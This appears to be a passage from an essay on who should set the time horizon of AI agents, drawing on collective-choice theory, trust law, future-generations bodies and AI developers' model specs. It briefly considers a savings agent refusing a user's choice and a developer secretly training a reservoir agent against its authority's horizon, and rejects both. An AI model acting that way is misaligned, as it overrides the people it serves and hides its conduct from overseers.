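A legislature or regulator can claim to act for everyone in the valley, including people who have never heard of the agent. It can also help people save without forcing them to. Britain, for example, requires employers to enrol eligible workers in a pension but lets the workers opt out. The share of eligible employees saving in a workplace pension rose from 55% in 2012 to 88% in 2021. Few people change a default like this one, so whoever sets it strongly influences how much people save.

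The same scheme shows how slow public bodies can be. An official commission proposed it in 2005, the first workers joined in 2012, and the minimum contribution didn't reach its full 8% until 2019. A developer could retrain a savings agent dozens of times in those fourteen years. Governments also reverse themselves, as the United States did when it dropped its 2% discount rate after little more than a year. And elections give a public body a mandate only from living voters, not from people who will be born in 2080.

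### Why a group cannot average its members' discount factors

*Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) proves that if a public body averages its citizens' time preferences to set an agent's horizon, the resulting choices can be inconsistent over time, even when every citizen's own choices are consistent.

Suppose a water board has two members, with yearly discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, and judges each plan by the average of their discounted benefits. It can release some water for a benefit of 10 or hold it for a benefit of 14 a year later. The impatient member values the later benefit at 7, so would always release the water. The patient member values it at 12.6, so would always wait.

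| When the benefit of 10 would arrive | Average value of the 10 | Average value of 14 a year later | The board prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10.0 | 9.8 | 10 |
| In year 1 | 7.0 | 7.4 | 14 |
| In year 5 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 14 |
| In year 10 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 14 |

The board therefore releases water this year and plans to start holding it next year. When next year comes, it releases the water again, although neither member has changed their mind. This happens because a benefit in year 5 keeps 59% of its weight for the patient member and only 3% for the impatient one, so the patient member dominates decisions about distant years while the impatient member prevails on decisions about today. In a large population with discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight at a delay of t years is exactly 1/(1 + t), so the group discounts hyperbolically even though each member discounts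 exponentially.

The board could average the discount factors themselves and use 0.7 throughout. This would make it consistent, but it would sometimes reject a plan that both members want. Take a scheme that yields 48 now, costs 140 next year and yields 100 the year after:

- The impatient member values it at 48 − 70 + 25 = 3.
- The patient member values it at 48 − 126 + 81 = 3.
- The board, at 0.7, values it at 48 − 98 + 49 = −1.

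Jackson and Yariv's theorem covers every smooth method of combining such preferences into one collective utility function. If members may have different discount factors, any such method that is time-consistent and never overrules a unanimous preference must follow one member's preferences and ignore everyone else's. Time consistency here means, roughly, that the group's ranking of two plans stays the same when both are delayed equally, or when both change in the same way in a period where they were identical. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) reaches a similar result when the date of the benefit is uncertain.

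Voting does not help. Suppose the board gains a third member, with a discount factor of 0.7, and has to choose among three plans:

| Plan | Benefits now, in one year and in two | Value at 0.5 | Value at 0.7 | Value at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29, 280, 0 | 169 | 225 | 281 |
| B | 0, 320, 0 | 160 | 224 | 288 |
| C | 125, 0, 200 | 175 | 223 | 287 |

Plan A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C, and C beats A. Whoever decides the order of the votes can therefore decide the result. Even A, the favourite of the member in the middle, loses to C. Jackson and Yariv prove that any voting rule that respects unanimity and has no dictator produces cycles like this one unless the range of plans is severely restricted.

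They also asked people in a laboratory to choose for groups whose members had different discount factors. Three-quarters of these planners were present-biased, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. A regulator who tries in good faith to balance everyone's interests might well be present-biased too.

### Ways round the theorem

The board can avoid reversals by committing itself. *Collective intertemporal choice* distinguishes two properties that always go together for a person who discounts exponentially but not for a group. A time-consistent group sticks to its original plan, while a time-invariant group judges the options by the same rule whenever it meets. The water board can be time-consistent if it gives up time invariance and counts every delay from the date it adopted the plan. It then holds the water in year 5, as it intended. But by then the impatient member, who began with half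 the influence, has about 5% of it.

An AI agent that served both members would also have to track how long ago the plan began, because the right balance between them depends on it. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) proves a version of the impossibility for reinforcement learning. The usual kind of reward can't capture this balance because it depends only on the agent's present situation and action. Researchers who merged several tasks into one agent had assumed equal time preferences "without justification".

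Another option is to weaken the unanimity condition. *Decreasing Impatience* (2021) cites two such proposals, by Feng and Ke and by Hayashi and Lombardi. Feng and Ke would bind the planner only when the members of every generation agree. In the example of 48, −140 and 100, next year's residents would face a cost of 140 followed by a gain of 100, and would object at any discount factor below 1. The board could then refuse the scheme without overruling a unanimous public. This seems the better option for a reservoir, because the original condition takes into account only the preferences of people alive when the board votes.

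The theorem's dictator is harmless when the decision affects only the dictator, which is nearly the case when a user sets the horizon of their own savings agent. So it makes sense to let people decide individually where the effects of their choices can be separated, and to keep collective decisions, with some form of commitment, for resources they have to share, such as reservoirs.

### Horizon choices in words

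Developers of language models already make choices of this kind in the documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models should go beyond the literal instruction and use judgment, while remaining faithful to what people intend. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage most relevant to horizons. The model should consider what the user seems to want immediately and how the user might respond to overlooked consequences or to a chance to think more carefully. It can point out that the user may regret sending an angry email. But OpenAI warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines that person's agency.

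Suppose a user asks a savings agent built on such a model to stop all pension payments and book a holiday. On the natural reading, the agent should tell the user what they will lose by retirement, then comply if they still want to go ahead. The user decides how much weight to give the later years. This is less paternalistic than training the agent with a γ of 0.999 and letting it refuse, though it relies on the user reading the warning.

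Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a hierarchy in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Developers are the businesses that build on OpenAI's models, so they are often the organisations that deploy the agent. Under the 2025 version of the Model Spec, nobody outside OpenAI could override its root and system rules, users and developers could override user-level defaults by saying so, and context alone could override guidelines. According to Mowshowitz, this hierarchy is fundamentally unchanged.

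One rule, that the model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions, did move from the root level to the user level. In March, OpenAI described that guidance as favouring reversible actions and avoiding nasty surprises. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although it may make little practical difference. It seems right that users of a savings agent can waive a precaution that protects their own money. But an engineer who waives it at a reservoir is not the person who would lose the stored water, so the authority that licenses the reservoir would need to impose its own limit.

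OpenAI gives users less say over some of their long-term interests. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that in October 2025 the company added a root-level section on supporting people's ties to the wider world, which discourages responses that could make users emotionally reliant on the assistant. The company has also committed to optimising responses for the user's benefit rather than for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. Both policies take something like the longer horizon that critics want for recommenders.

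In its current constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. It also asks Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and accepts reliance on Claude only where the user would endorse it on reflection. Businesses that deploy Claude can restrict or adjust its defaults but may not turn it against the users it is serving, and users can make further adjustments within what the business allows. Anthropic relies more on its model's judgment than OpenAI does, so users may find it harder to predict when Claude will bring up their long-term interests. When an adult is deciding what to do with their own savings, a model following either company's document should usually give a frank warning and then leave the decision to the user.

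Neither approach gives a number of years for "long-term" or a way to weigh a farmer's harvest this summer against storage in 2106. Anthropic says that the constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A reservoir controller trained from scratch would have no such document unless its developer wrote one.

These documents are also the work of company staff, though both companies ask outsiders for comments. OpenAI revised its Model Spec at least five times between September 2025 and October 2026. Such frequent revision is a great advantage when a rule turns out to be harmful, but an agency that had approved a reservoir agent based on one version would have to keep checking whether the rules it had relied on were still there.

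### Trustees and guardians of the future

Trust law has long governed people who set horizons for others. A trust often pays income to one person for life and then passes the capital to someone else. High-yielding investments that lose value favour the first person, and those that gain value slowly favour the second. English law requires the trustee to act fairly between them, so the trustee cannot simply adopt the preferences of whoever receives the income now.

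Enforcing that duty can be hard. In one English case, a bank managed the Nestle family's trust from 1922, paying the income to older relatives until a granddaughter received the capital in 1986. The fund had grown from roughly £50,000 to £269,000, and she argued that competent management would have made it worth over £1 million. In 1992 the Court of Appeal criticised the bank for misunderstanding its powers and failing to review the investments regularly, but she lost because she could not prove that a prudent trustee would have left her better off. Future residents of the valley are in a weaker position than she was, because they do not yet exist and cannot sue.

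Under English law, most private trusts created since 2010 can tie up property for no more than 125 years. This limit keeps later generations from being bound indefinitely by the wishes of the dead, a danger that advocates of long horizons sometimes overlook. If nobody could reprogram an agent that manages a reservoir, it would similarly impose this generation's plan on later people who may have better information.

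Wales has gone further than most countries in giving future people a representative. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies to take account of the long-term effects of their decisions. A commissioner can review what these bodies do and make recommendations. They must publish a response, but the commissioner cannot overrule them.

The best-known sign that the Act has had an effect is the Welsh first minister's rejection in 2019 of a motorway near Newport that would have cost well over £1 billion. The commissioner had opposed the motorway, though a planning inspector had recommended approval. The first minister cited the cost and the environmental damage, so it's hard to tell how much the Act contributed. In the same year, campaigners invoked the Act against a school closure, and a High Court judge treated its duty as a general aspiration that individuals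 could not enforce. The Act has probably changed how Welsh officials argue for projects more than what a court can make them do.

Weak institutions of this kind can also disappear. Israel's parliament created a commission for future generations in 2001 and let it lapse when its first commissioner's term ended in 2006. Hungary elected an independent commissioner in 2008, then merged the post into the general ombudsman's office in 2012.

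The clearest effect came from a court ruling in March 2021, when Germany's constitutional court found part of the country's climate law unconstitutional because it left too much of the emissions cuts until after 2030. Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target for cutting emissions from 55% to 65% and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. The successful claimants were living people, many of them young, who argued that late cuts would restrict their own freedom. The most effective protection for the future therefore depended on a binding rule and living people with the right to enforce it, rather than on anyone speaking for the unborn.

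### Dividing authority by who bears the consequences

The people who will bear the consequences, or a body that answers for them, should decide how much later outcomes count, and the developer should decide how to train an agent that meets that objective. This division makes the four claims easier to reconcile. The decisions are separate because a γ that works well in training may imply a shorter horizon than people want.

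| Decision | Savings agent | Reservoir agent |
|---|---|---|
| How much later outcomes count | The user, who compares plans in pounds and years | A public water authority, which fixes the rule for ten years at a time |
| The default if nobody chooses | The pensions regulator | None, so the agent waits for the authority |
| Training settings such as γ | The developer | The developer, who simulates the results over the authority's full period |
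| Daily instructions | The user | The power company, within the authority's limits |
| Who can object | The user, by changing the plan or leaving | Any resident in court, and a guardian for later residents |

In this scheme, the bank has no say over the savings agent's horizon, because its fees give it a reason to distort the choice. It must still ensure that the agent works and that users understand the plans. At the reservoir, the ten-year term is a compromise in light of Jackson and Yariv's theorem. The authority counts delays from the start of the term, so it cannot decide each spring to put off flushing the silt, but the next authority can change the plan. A longer term would protect the plan better but give later voters less control.

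The household battery falls between the two cases, because the tenant gains from heavy use and the landlord pays for the wear. Both can represent their own interests, so the lease could set the charge per cycle, and the developer's 3% would apply only if it didn't. The neighbours whose grid the agents might overload are not parties to the lease, so the grid operator would have to act for them.

### Objections to the division

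A user's choice of horizon can affect other people. If a savings agent lets its user reach old age with nothing, taxpayers or the user's children may have to help. If millions of people use the same agent, its default horizon could affect house prices and pension funds. These effects are a good reason for a public default and perhaps a compulsory minimum pension, but not for letting a regulator choose every user's horizon, since nearly everything adults do with their money affects others in some way.

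Somebody also has to decide who bears the consequences, and a short horizon can hide some of those people. A power company that looks two years ahead will honestly report that the reservoir agent affects only its present customers. The test of who is affected therefore has to use a longer horizon than the agent does, and someone other than the company should apply it. An engineer could estimate how long a year of neglected silt would reduce the water supply. That still requires a judgment about which effects are too small or too uncertain to count, but that judgment is easier to dispute in public than a horizon set in code.

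Critics may also doubt that a guardian for later residents represents anybody, since the guardian can't ask those residents what they want and may use the post to promote personal opinions about growth or nature. The objection is fair when the guardian has to judge whether people in 2106 will prefer a lake to a wetland. It is weaker for drinking water, which they will need whatever their tastes. A guardian who can demand reasons and take the authority to court over basic needs would have a narrower but stronger mandate than the Welsh commissioner.

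Finally, a water authority may choose too short a horizon, because its members face elections and cheap electricity this year wins more votes than storage capacity in 80 years. A developer with a longer view might then help later residents more by secretly training the agent to flush the silt anyway, but residents could not tell that developer from one who secretly shortened the horizon to please a customer, and they could not remove either one. The developer can instead refuse the contract or publish a simulation of the reservoir in 2106, and the authority would then have to defend its choice to voters.
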